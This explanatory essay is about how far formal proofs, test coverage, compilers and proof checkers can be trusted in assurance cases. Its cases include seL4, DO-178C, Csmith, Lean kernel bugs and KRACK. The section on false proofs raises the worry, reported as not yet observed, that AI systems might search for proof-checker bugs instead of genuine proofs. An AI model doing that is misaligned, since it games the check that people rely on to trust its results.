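A kernel can follow its specification exactly and still let one program read another program's private data, if the specification permits it. A proof of functional correctness supports only the last of the four claims, that the implementation meets the specification. To show that seL4 is secure, its developers also had to prove that the specification meets security requirements.

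Programs on seL4 hold capabilities, tokens that give the right to use a particular object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel. A policy describes what rights each part of the system may have over the others. The integrity proof shows that a program can change only what the policy allows, and an accompanying proof shows that it cannot acquire more rights than the policy gives it. The two proofs together took only 7.4 person-months, because the developers worked with the short abstract specification and the refinement proof showed that the results also held for the code.

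Confidentiality was harder to prove, because reading a secret does not change it. The proof compares two runs of the system that start out identical in everything a given program is allowed to read, but may differ elsewhere. If the parts the program may read still match after each step, it has received no information it should not have.

This proof required a change to the kernel. The original scheduler's choice of which part of the system to run next could depend on what the other parts were doing, so one part could have passed information to another through the timing of its turns. The code had been proved to match its specification, but the specification allowed this leak. The developers changed the scheduler to run the parts in a fixed rotation.

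The abstract specification also left some choices open, which made confidentiality harder to prove. Suppose program 1 can see a value that the specification lets the kernel set to either 0 or 1. A kernel that always chooses 0 refines the specification. So does a kernel that chooses the opposite of program 2's secret bit, but that kernel reveals the secret to program 1. The developers had to remove every such choice that a program could observe. The confidentiality proof took about 41 person-months, roughly half of them spent changing the kernel and its specifications and repairing the earlier proofs.

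The confidentiality theorem has conditions too. The system must be set up according to the policy, and all interrupts except the timer's must be off. The models also leave out time, so a program might still learn a secret by measuring how long something takes. Klein and colleagues accept that the theorem "is not an iron-clad statement of security".

### Which versions have proofs

Each proof applies to a specific processor architecture and set of features. The table draws on the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and later news, and on *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4. A dash means these sources report no completed proof. MCS is a version of seL4 for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks with deadlines.

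| Configuration | C code meets specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, other boards and virtual machines | Yes | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, MCS | Yes, since 2026 | – | – | – |
| 32-bit Arm, MCS | Design only | – | – | – |
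| 64-bit x86 | Yes, without the fast message path | – | – | – |

A manufacturer who writes "runs on a verified kernel" in an assurance case therefore needs a sideclaim that the product uses one of these verified configurations. The July 2026 release, for example, fixed a flaw that let an attacker run arbitrary code inside the kernel in an unverified x86 configuration for virtual machines. The proofs don't cover that configuration, so they could not have been evidence against the flaw.

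### How airliner software gets its evidence

Developers of airliner software normally support the same claim, that code meets its specification, by satisfying the objectives in DO-178C. How many apply depends on the worst effect that a failure of the software could have. Some objectives also require independence, which means that people other than the developers must do the checking. Rushby gives the numbers:

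| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |

Level A adds only two objectives to Level B, but it requires independence for 12 more objectives than Level B does. One added objective concerns how thoroughly tests exercise the code. The other concerns machine instructions that the developers cannot trace back to the source code, usually because the compiler added them. The seL4 developers used proof to deal with the same gap between source code and machine code.

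DO-178C bases testing on the written requirements, which are part of the specification. For each requirement, testers write cases with normal and abnormal inputs and work out the correct results in advance. They then run the cases and measure which parts of the code ran. If some part never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something no requirement calls for. The developers must find out which and correct it. They may not simply write a test to run that part, because a test derived from the code would tend to confirm whatever the code does.

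The required test coverage becomes stricter from Level C to Level A. Level C requires the tests to execute every statement. Level B also requires every decision, such as the expression in an "if" statement, to come out both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition, meaning a single true-or-false part of a decision, can change the decision's outcome on its own.

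### Four tests for one decision

Suppose, as an invented example, that a thrust reverser may open if the airplane is on the ground (A) and either the pilot (B) or an automatic system (C) has commanded it. The decision is "A and (B or C)". It has eight possible combinations of inputs, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A | B | C | Reverser opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
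| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests. For 20 conditions the minimum is 21 tests, whereas trying every combination would take more than a million.

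Suppose the programmer leaves out the parentheses and writes "A and B or C". Most programming languages parse this as "(A and B) or C", so the automatic system could open the reverser in flight. All four tests still give the expected results. They also achieve full MC/DC for the faulty code, because the same pairs of tests show that each condition affects the result.

Replacing test 2 with one in which A and B are false and C is true would have exposed the fault, because the reverser should stay closed but the faulty code opens it. The new set also achieves 100% MC/DC for the correct decision, so both sets have full coverage but only the new one finds the bug. A proof would also have found it, because it covers all eight combinations of A, B and C.

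Engineers measure whether tests derived from the requirements pass and exercise every condition in this way. If so, they infer that the testing was thorough and that the software contains no code without a purpose. This inference needs a justification, because software can have complete coverage and still contain a serious fault. Incomplete coverage is more informative, since it points to a specific piece of code that someone has to explain.

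The result of a test also depends on the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the result counts as a pass. If the testers misread the requirement in the same way as the programmer, the wrong answer passes. DO-178C reduces this risk by asking whether each requirement is clear enough to test. Rushby examined the value of that question in a small probability model in which software had passed both testing and formal verification. The model measured how well the evidence E discriminates between the claim C, that the software is correct, and its negation:

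[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

The measure runs from −1 to 1. Adding a favourable assessment of the specification raised it from 0.49 to 0.76, although the probability that the software was correct hardly changed. The measure rose because a clear specification makes testers more likely to interpret a pass correctly. This reason matters more than the exact figures, which are calculated from judgements.

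### Recovering the argument behind the list

DO-178C does not explain how its objectives combine to make software safe. A committee chose them by discussion and by revising earlier editions. Rushby reconstructed the reasoning behind the section on reviewing high-level software requirements. The section seems intended to show that these requirements correctly represent what the wider aircraft system needs from the software. Two of its objectives support that claim directly, one by checking that nothing is missing or wrong and the other by checking that nothing is superfluous. The purpose of the other five is less obvious, but Rushby interprets some of them as reasons to trust the first two checks. For example, reviewers are more likely to notice an error in a requirement if it is precise enough to test.

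Michael Holloway of NASA did this for the whole standard in *Explicate '78* (2015), which turns the standard's implicit reasoning into an explicit assurance case. Such a reconstruction can show which claim each objective supports and which claims have little support, but it cannot establish that the committee had this argument in mind or that the argument explains the good safety record.

The Overarching Properties begin from the other end. A group of regulators, researchers and companies, with support from the FAA, asked what any approval method ought to establish, and settled on three properties:

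- Intent: the written description of the intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want.
- Correctness: the implementation does what that description calls for, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the description does not call for has no unacceptable effect.

Validation addresses intent, and verification addresses correctness. Innocuity covers the extras that end up in most products, such as a leftover test routine or an unused feature of a purchased component. Coverage measurements help to find such extras, while seL4's refinement proof limits what they can do. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* describes the kernel as implementing its specification "and nothing more", so leftover code can do no harm that the specification does not already allow. The refinement proof does not address intent, as the change to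 the scheduler showed.

A developer who uses the Overarching Properties must argue that the product has all three properties, using whatever evidence suits the product. This gives the developer more freedom than having to meet 71 objectives, but regulators have more to judge.

### A fixed list or an explicit argument

With a fixed list of objectives, a supplier can plan and price the work before it starts, and a regulator can hold every supplier to the same standard. The safety record of airliner software is also very good. But suppliers satisfy all the objectives that apply to them, so we cannot tell from the record which objectives prevent accidents. The record may also be partly due to experienced engineers, or to backup systems that hide software faults.

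DO-178C accepts alternative methods if the supplier can show that they achieve the objectives, but this is difficult because the standard does not explain what its own methods achieve. For example, if a supplier has proved that its code meets the specification, whether it must still measure MC/DC depends on the purpose of the measurement. If the only purpose is to show that the tests were thorough, a proof that covers every input makes the measurement unnecessary. If the tests are also meant to check the compiled program on real hardware, they remain necessary, because a proof assumes that the hardware behaves as its model does. The cache fault in seL4 was in an assumption of this kind. DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C, gives guidance on replacing some reviews and tests with proof, but suppliers will face the same kind of question with other new methods.

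People who write an explicit argument for their own product tend to look for evidence that confirms it, and Rushby regards this confirmation bias as the main objection to assurance cases. A list of required evidence offers some protection, because it includes evidence that the supplier might have preferred not to collect. Rushby proposes having several reviewers with different points of view search the argument for defeaters, which works only if the reviewers have enough time and expertise.

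The safety record is a good reason to keep the list for software that resembles what airliners already use, but a much weaker reason to apply it unchanged to software that learns from data, because the record includes no such software. Regulators could also keep the list as the normal route and publish the argument behind it. A supplier who wanted to replace one objective would then know which step of the argument the replacement had to support, and could leave the other objectives unchanged.

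## Compilers and proof checkers: how far the tools can be trusted

Tools produce much of the evidence in an assurance case, so every claim that rests on a tool's report is open to doubts about the tool. How serious those doubts are depends on what a fault in the tool can do. A compiler produces the machine code that runs on the airplane, so a compiler bug can put an error into a program whose source code is correct. A static analyser, which searches source code for mistakes without running it, doesn't change the program. At worst it overlooks an error that was already there, and a test or a reviewer may still find it.

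Under DO-330, the aviation guideline on tools published with DO-178C in 2011, a developer must qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody checks its output. Qualifying a tool means supplying evidence that it does its job. DO-330 has five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

| Software level | Tool can insert an error | Tool can only miss errors, but its result justifies skipping other work | Tool can only miss errors |
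|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-1, the tool's makers must work about as strictly as the makers of Level A software. At TQL-5, nobody has to show how the tool was built. The user writes down what it should do and shows that it does this in their own setting. The middle column applies when, for example, an analyser finds no possible division by zero and the developer therefore drops some of the tests with abnormal inputs. An error that the analyser misses is then less likely to be caught.

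Because a compiler can insert errors, developers of airliner software check its output. They seldom qualify the compiler itself. They test the compiled program and, at Level A, also account for machine instructions they cannot trace to the source. The seL4 developers checked the output by proof, and engineers on the Sizewell B reactor compared the source code with the contents of the computers' memory. Testing gives less protection than either of these methods, because a compiler bug may affect only inputs that no test includes.

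### Random programs as a test of compilers

Researchers who looked systematically for compiler bugs found that they were common. Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr, at the University of Utah, wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, and in 2011 they reported the results of using it for three years.

Random tests need a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is correct, but nobody knows in advance what a random program should print. The Utah researchers had each generated program end by printing a checksum of its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, or with one compiler at several optimisation levels, and compared the checksums. If one compiled version prints a different checksum from the rest, its compiler is probably at fault. This method would fail if most of the compilers made the same mistake, but the researchers never saw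 that happen.

Comparing compilers' results is fair only if the C standard allows just one answer. The standard leaves many operations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest value a signed integer can hold, and a correct compiler may do anything with a program that performs one. Csmith therefore adds guards to the arithmetic in its programs and analyses pointers as it generates them, to avoid undefined behaviour. Without these precautions, most of the disagreements between compilers would have been false alarms.

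The researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tried crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Ordinary coverage measurements did little to reveal the problem. Adding 10,000 random programs to GCC's own test suite barely increased the share of GCC's code that the tests executed, even though programs of this kind were exposing bugs that the suite had missed.

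One of the compilers was CompCert, which its developers had verified with the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq). Csmith found wrong-code bugs in the unverified part of CompCert's front end. It also found that CompCert could generate a PowerPC instruction with a number too large for its 16-bit field. CompCert's model of the processor omitted the limit on that field because the developers expected the assembler, which turns instructions into binary, to reject such numbers, and it did. The researchers found no wrong-code bugs in the verified middle of the compiler, where other compilers had many. They then tested the version under development in early 2011 for about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code bugs in any part of it.

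Six processor-years of testing with programs generated by Csmith found no failures in CompCert's proved middle stages, while the same test found faults in every competing compiler. This is unusually good evidence for the value of a proof, because the result would have been very improbable if those stages had been as faulty as the middle stages of other compilers. The test covered only the kinds of program that Csmith generates.

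### What CompCert's users still have to trust

CompCert's theorem says that the compiled program behaves in a way the source program allows, provided the source has no undefined behaviour. The bugs that Csmith found lay at the edges of that theorem, and there are more edges than these:

- CompCert's formal definition of C has to agree with what programmers and the C standard mean by the same text.
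- Before the verified stages begin, a preprocessor expands the source and unverified code works out its types.
- Coq's kernel has to be sound. A separate tool then translates the verified compiler from Coq into the programming language OCaml, and the OCaml compiler turns it into a program that runs.
- Some stages call ordinary OCaml code that Coq treats as mathematical functions, which always return the same result for the same input. Real OCaml code can break this rule.
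- The formal model of the processor includes simplified instructions, such as one that allocates a stack frame. Unverified code expands these into real instructions, and an assembler and a linker finish the job.

CompCert calls some OCaml code that it does not have to trust. For example, an unverified program decides which variables to keep in the processor's registers, and a verified checker examines the result. If the decision is wrong, the checker rejects it and compilation fails, so the unverified program can waste the user's time but cannot insert an error, in DO-330's terms.

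A more radical way to deal with this list is to prove properties of the machine code directly. In 2026, researchers did this for xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel. Their proof does not require trust in GCC or the linker, but it still relies on Rocq and on a model of the RISC-V processor, its memory and its devices. Another 2026 result follows the pattern that Csmith found in CompCert. A crafted 156-byte ZIP file could make a program written in the proof language Lean overflow a block of memory, because of a fault in the C code of Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses. A proof about the Lean source could not have revealed that fault.

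### How proof checkers limit what must be trusted

Proof assistants such as Coq, Isabelle and Lean divide the work as CompCert's register allocator does. People, search programs or AI systems look for a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each inference against a fixed set of logical rules. The kernel rejects any faulty proof that a bug in the search produces, so only a bug in the kernel itself can make a false theorem pass. A kernel with such a bug is called unsound, and if it accepts a proof of "False", that proof can be used to prove any other statement.

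Coq and Lean also record the complete proof as an object that other programs can recheck. Lean can export this object to a file. Nanoda, a kernel Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust, can then check the file without running any of the original Lean code. Carneiro, who is writing another checker called lean4lean, says Lean's designers chose a simpler kernel than Coq's partly because of periodic news that Coq's was unsound. He adds that they advertised Lean's multiple external checkers as a further safeguard.

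The third safeguard is a list of the axioms behind a theorem. Most Lean proofs use at most three. One makes two statements equal if they imply each other, another is the axiom of choice, and the last lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as identical. If an author leaves a gap, marked in Lean by the word "sorry", an extra axiom appears in the list. The same happens if the proof runs compiled code and accepts its answer, because the theorem then depends on Lean's compiler and runtime too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) uses a bug in the function that extracts part of a string to give a tiny "proof" of the theorem. Lean marked it as correct, but the kernel was not at fault. The list of axioms shows that the proof relies on the compiler.

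The axioms themselves could contradict one another. For assurance that they don't, mathematicians rely on a comparison with set theory, the usual foundation of their subject. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 result that standard set theory can be translated into a logic like Lean's, and that a version of that logic can be translated back into set theory with some additional large infinite sets. A contradiction in such a logic would therefore give a contradiction in an extended set theory that logicians have studied for decades.

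### False proofs that passed

Kernels do have bugs, and the Coq developers' list of critical ones grew by about one a year on average. Many require a strange construction that nobody would write by accident, so they hardly threaten CompCert, whose developers had no reason to cheat. The list of axioms can also be wrong. VulnCheck describes a way to prove "False" in Rocq, with one of its consistency checks switched off, that leaves this list empty, though Rocq's separate checker rejects the file.

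In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, produced with AI help. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, another proof checker. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traces the error to the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, which are data types that refer to themselves through another type, such as a tree that contains a list of trees. In some of these definitions, a parameter disappeared before the kernel had checked it, so an author could hide a meaningless expression there. Nanoda did check the parameter, but an unrelated bug let the hidden expression through. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before the report on Lean's kernel, but the disproof had been checked with a week-old copy that lacked the fix.

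Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the report. An OpenAI researcher then used an AI system specialised in security to search the kernel and found several more mistakes, which the developers also fixed. Lean's online service for comparing proofs with their statements now runs nanoda by default.

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic blog, 2026) that independent checking is a poor safeguard. He knew of no case in which an external checker had caught an unsound proof that a kernel had accepted, and both the kernel and the checker had accepted the Collatz disproof. He would prefer a simpler logic, in which inductive types are built from basic principles outside the kernel, where mistakes in them cannot make it unsound. De Moura replies that the disproof needed a separate bug in each of two programs. Nanoda also caught all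 the mistakes that the AI search found in Lean's kernel.

Both arguments are sound within limits. The fault was in the kind of feature that Paulson wants to keep out of kernels, which supports his case for a simpler logic. But the AI search, which de Moura reported two days after Paulson's post, supplied the evidence for external checkers that Paulson had found missing, even though nobody had yet used those mistakes in a published proof. The episode also means that checkers now have to withstand deliberate searches for bugs. An honest author is unlikely to hit an obscure bug by chance, but someone who searches for one can build a proof around it. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, mentions the worry that AI systems might look for kernel bugs instead of proofs, but has not seen one do so without being asked.

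### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

This worry mattered four months later, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof, released on 20 November 2026, was 17 million lines of Lean with no conventional paper. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No one could have read the proof in time to judge it, but Lean's users certified it as correct the next day.

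*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Xena post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, lists four questions. Does the formal statement say what the informal one says? Does the code compile? Does the code prove the formal statement? Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug? Computers can answer the last three questions, but not the first.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, each describe a set of machine checks. Together with those in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they cover the different ways in which the code could have misled people:

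| Check | Result | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors | Missing or broken parts |
| List the axioms used | The three standard ones | Gaps and hidden assumptions |
| Compare the copy of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, with the official one | Identical, byte for byte | An altered definition |
| Compare the theorem with a separate file containing only the statement | Exact match, by two tools | A different theorem under the same name |
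| Recheck the exported proof with other kernels | Accepted | A bug in one kernel |

The list of axioms mattered because Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the string bug behind Ilunga's false proof. The Riemann proof uses only the three standard axioms, so it does not rely on compiled code and could not have exploited that bug. Rechecking an exported file has a similar purpose, because the file is inert data and malicious code in the original could not interfere with the checkers.

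One checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two other checkers could not handle one type in the proof, so they neither accepted the proof nor found an error in it. A newer version of one of them accepted everything.

### What people had to read

The machines established that a particular formula follows from Lean's axioms. Whether the formula says what Riemann conjectured is a question about meaning, so people had to read it. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is:

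for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2

Riemann's conjecture of 1859 concerns the zeta function ζ. Where the real part of s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend the function smoothly to every other complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. In the Lean statement, −2(n + 1) gives exactly these numbers because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The statement also includes the condition s ≠ 1 because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, and any value at 1 is only a convention.

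The definition of ζ also needs checking, because a wrong definition could make the formula false. If the library had defined ζ by the infinite sum alone, the function would have had false zeros across half the plane, because Lean returns 0 where a sum has no finite value, and the formula would have been false. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* omits a related conjecture because Mathlib's definition of the function it concerns has this flaw. For the zeta function, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work behind the formal statement. A reader can check the definition without following the whole construction, because Mathlib also contains proofs that its ζ equals the infinite sum where the real part is greater than 1 and that it is smooth everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so a mathematician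 who reads the statements of these two theorems can be sure that Mathlib's ζ is Riemann's.

A proof is some evidence that a statement has the right meaning, because many slips make a statement false, and a false statement has no valid proof. Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem written without excluding zero, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Slips that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If ζ had accidentally been defined as a function with no zeros, the Riemann hypothesis would have been trivially true, and every kernel would have accepted the proof.

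People don't need to read the 17 million lines of proof this way, because the final formula doesn't depend on what those lines mean. If Claude gave an intermediate object a misleading name or an odd definition, the kernel still checked every inference that used it. A person has to understand the intermediate ideas in an ordinary proof to see whether each step follows, whereas the kernel checks each step by applying its rules. Nanoda checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that Alpöge's results depend on. The file containing only the statements imports only Mathlib, and experts had already examined Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis.

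Other formal results require people to read much more. Buzzard describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. An AI wrote these definitions, and nobody claimed to have checked them carefully. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not include a statement of the main theorem. A proof checker can correctly accept such code without verifying the result in the paper.

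Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines with identical statements. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels, and all accepted it. If the original had passed only because of a kernel bug, the same flaw would have had to survive the rewriting and pass all six kernels. An explanation for human readers was taking longer. The second version of Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, which appeared on 22 November, still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen unproved statements. The Lean code proves what the guide does not, so this leaves no gap in the proof, but mathematicians knew the hypothesis was true before they understood why.

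### Who checks the checker

Two of the programs that accepted the original proof were verified. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which Claude wrote and verified under Breitner's supervision. The proof of its correctness shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of "False" if the set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes like those behind the Collatz disproof. But the official Lean kernel checked that proof, and Lean's compiler compiled con-leche, so con-leche cannot by itself settle doubts about the kernel and the compiler. A proof about the compiler would also need a checker, which would need to be verified in turn.

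In reply, Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura expects most of the remaining faults to be in Lean's compiler or runtime, and thinks Rust's are very unlikely to have the same ones. A false proof would then have to get past both programs for unrelated reasons. Csmith also worked because different compilers rarely made the same mistake on the same program.

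The benefit of adding checkers depends on how different they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a false proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past any one checker. If two checkers have no faults in common, the chance of getting past both is 1 in a million. If 1% of the false proofs that pass one also pass the other because of a shared fault, the chance rises to about 1 in 90,000. Adding a third checker with the same shared faults lowers the chance only to about 1 in 100,000. Shared faults do occur. Carneiro's lean4lean copied the official kernel's treatment of inductive types, so it had the same bug that let the Collatz disproof through, and its agreement with the kernel on that point provided no further evidence.

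These figures also assume that nobody has chosen the proof to fit the checkers' faults, as Kumar's disproof was for two of them. Using checkers that the proof's author could not have tried in advance helps against a deliberate search for such faults. The independent checkers for the Riemann proof included several from third parties, in different programming languages. They still shared the rules of Lean's logic, and the official kernel and con-leche's proof rely on those rules being consistent. Anyone who doubts their consistency can use a proof assistant with a simpler logic, such as HOL Light, which has a verified version called Candle, but would have to trust that logic instead.

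## Verified distributed systems and Wi-Fi: when the formal model leaves something out

Even a bug-free proof checker establishes only that one formal text follows from others. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for the faults that remain in systems with such proofs. They chose three research prototypes of distributed systems, in which several servers hold copies of the same data so that the service survives if one crashes. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are hard to implement because the network may lose, delay or duplicate any message and a server may crash between any two steps.

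Two of the prototypes, IronFleet and Verdi, make a group of servers behave like a single reliable one. The third, Chapar, provides a weaker guarantee called causal consistency, under which a user who has seen an effect can also see its cause.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months. They read the code and documentation, worked out what each proof took for granted, and tested whether it was true, partly with a program that duplicated network packets and made disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 bugs in all:

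| Where the bug was | Number | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | Let an incorrect program pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | Report success wrongly (2) or stop the prover from running (1) |
| Interface with unverified code | 11 | Crash or hang a server (9) or give incorrect results without a crash (2) |

The interface, or "shim layer", is usually a few hundred lines of code that connect the verified program to the network and the disk. The proofs assume that this code behaves in a certain way, much as seL4's proof assumes that cache operations are correct. Verdi's shim layer, for example, saved a snapshot of the data after every 1,000 events but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps destroyed the data.

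### A request that could count twice

One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet, which included a simple counter as an example application. A client that gets no reply to an increment request sends it again, and the network may also duplicate the packet. The server should recognise the copies and increment the counter only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it.

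Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap by changing seven lines of code to disable duplicate handling. The altered program still passed verification, although its counter could now add two for a single request. Tests of the original program could not have revealed the gap, because that program worked. The gap would have mattered if a programmer had later broken duplicate handling by accident and relied on the proof to catch the mistake.

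IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification left this out, but they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug. They had aimed to prove linearizability, meaning roughly that the group of servers behaves like one server handling requests one at a time. As they understood the term, it does not include handling each request exactly once, and an application could remove duplicates itself. Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally expect exactly-once handling from such a system. The disagreement was over what a user would take the theorem to mean, since both sides agreed about what it covered. The developers added a comment to the code to make the omission clear, a useful remedy that took little effort.

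### What the absence of protocol bugs shows

Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the protocols themselves, although they looked specifically for them. For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in use. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system.

They attribute the difference to redundancy. One mistake is enough to cause a failure in ordinary code, but a mistake in verified code goes undetected only if the specification or the tool also has a fault that happens to hide it.

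The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Fonseca and colleagues point out. The unverified systems had many more features and users, so their bugs had more chances to be found. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other techniques at the same cost. That objection applies to any claim that proof is the best use of a budget. It matters less for the pattern within the three prototypes, where the same people searched the same programs and found 11 bugs in a thin unverified layer and none in the protocols. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its interface.

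Testers can also use the pattern to decide where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the specification, the tools and the interface, but not the verified code, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### KRACK: a secret key installed twice

The Wi-Fi security standard WPA2, which almost everyone used, had a similar gap. As Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) explains, a device and an access point agree on a fresh secret key in WPA2's "four-way handshake", and a separate mechanism then uses that key to encrypt each packet the device sends. Researchers had proved both the handshake and the encryption secure. In October 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* showed that an attacker within range could still read some of the traffic.

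The encryption combines the key K with a packet number n to produce a stream of bits F(K, n), and adds this stream to the message m bit by bit to give the encrypted text c:

c = m ⊕ F(K, n)

The device must never use the same packet number twice with one key. If it does, both messages get the same stream, which cancels out when the two encrypted texts are added together:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

Anyone who knows one of the messages can then work out the other without ever learning the key.

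A device restarts its packet count when it installs a key. The standard lets the access point resend a handshake message that seems to have been lost, and a device that received the message again reinstalled the same key. The device therefore restarted its packet count without changing the key.

The handshake proof established, among other things, that the key stays secret, and this remained true throughout. But the proof did not specify when a device should install the key, or that it should do so only once. In a talk also titled *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef pointed out that the proofs did not model repeated messages and that nobody had proved the combination of handshake and encryption secure. In assurance-case terms, the evidence supported the claim that the key is secret, and people took it to mean that the data is private. That inference needed the sideclaim that no device ever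 reuses a packet number with the same key, and there was no evidence for it.

*Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, a post by the formal verification company Galois, argues that the attack does not refute the earlier proofs because they deliberately excluded the behaviour it exploits. The post blames the way people present such work, particularly claims like "we have proved this protocol secure", and adds that a clear account of what a proof covers helps other researchers see where to look next. This is a fair defence of the theorems, but it means that an assurance case citing a proof should list what the proof excludes, in words that readers who cannot follow the mathematics will understand.

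A more detailed model could have exposed the problem. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) models the handshake together with the encryption, the separate handshake for group keys and the sleep mode. This was the first model detailed enough to detect the attacks, and the paper uses it to argue that the corrected protocol provides the security claimed for it. The successor standard, WPA3, describes its authentication protocol at two levels, as a message exchange and as a state machine inside each device. According to *What a Mesh*, which models both, earlier verification had again concentrated on the message exchange.

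### Three questions about any formal evidence

The faults in these cases suggest three questions to ask whenever a case relies on formal verification:

1. Does the formal property mean the same as the informal claim?
2. Did the check succeed?
3. Does success on the model carry over to the system?

IronFleet's missing requirement is a failure on the first question, and the interface bugs are failures on the third. KRACK involved both kinds of failure, because keeping a key secret does not guarantee that the data stays private, and the model left out repeated messages.

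When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool would report that any program had passed, even one that asserted something false. The tool stopped reading the verifier's output after the error count, so it missed a later message about the crash. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because the package contained incompatible libraries. A simple safeguard is to run the tools on a program that should fail and confirm that it does.

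Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, include similar questions in a template, which is a reusable pattern for part of an assurance case. It covers model checking, in which a program examines every state that a model of the system can reach. In their example, the claim is that whenever an alarm occurs in the model, a safe state eventually follows:

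- The formula G(Alarm ⇒ F(Safe)) correctly expresses the claim.
  - Evidence: expert opinion.
- The model checker found no violation of the formula.
  - Evidence: the tool's result.
- A successful result justifies the conclusion that there are no violations.
  - Evidence: expert opinion.

G means "at every moment" and F means "then or at some later moment". A reviewer of the first subclaim should notice that the formula sets no deadline, so a medical pump that took a week after the alarm to become safe would satisfy it. The formula also holds in a model where the alarm never occurs, perhaps because somebody forgot to connect it.

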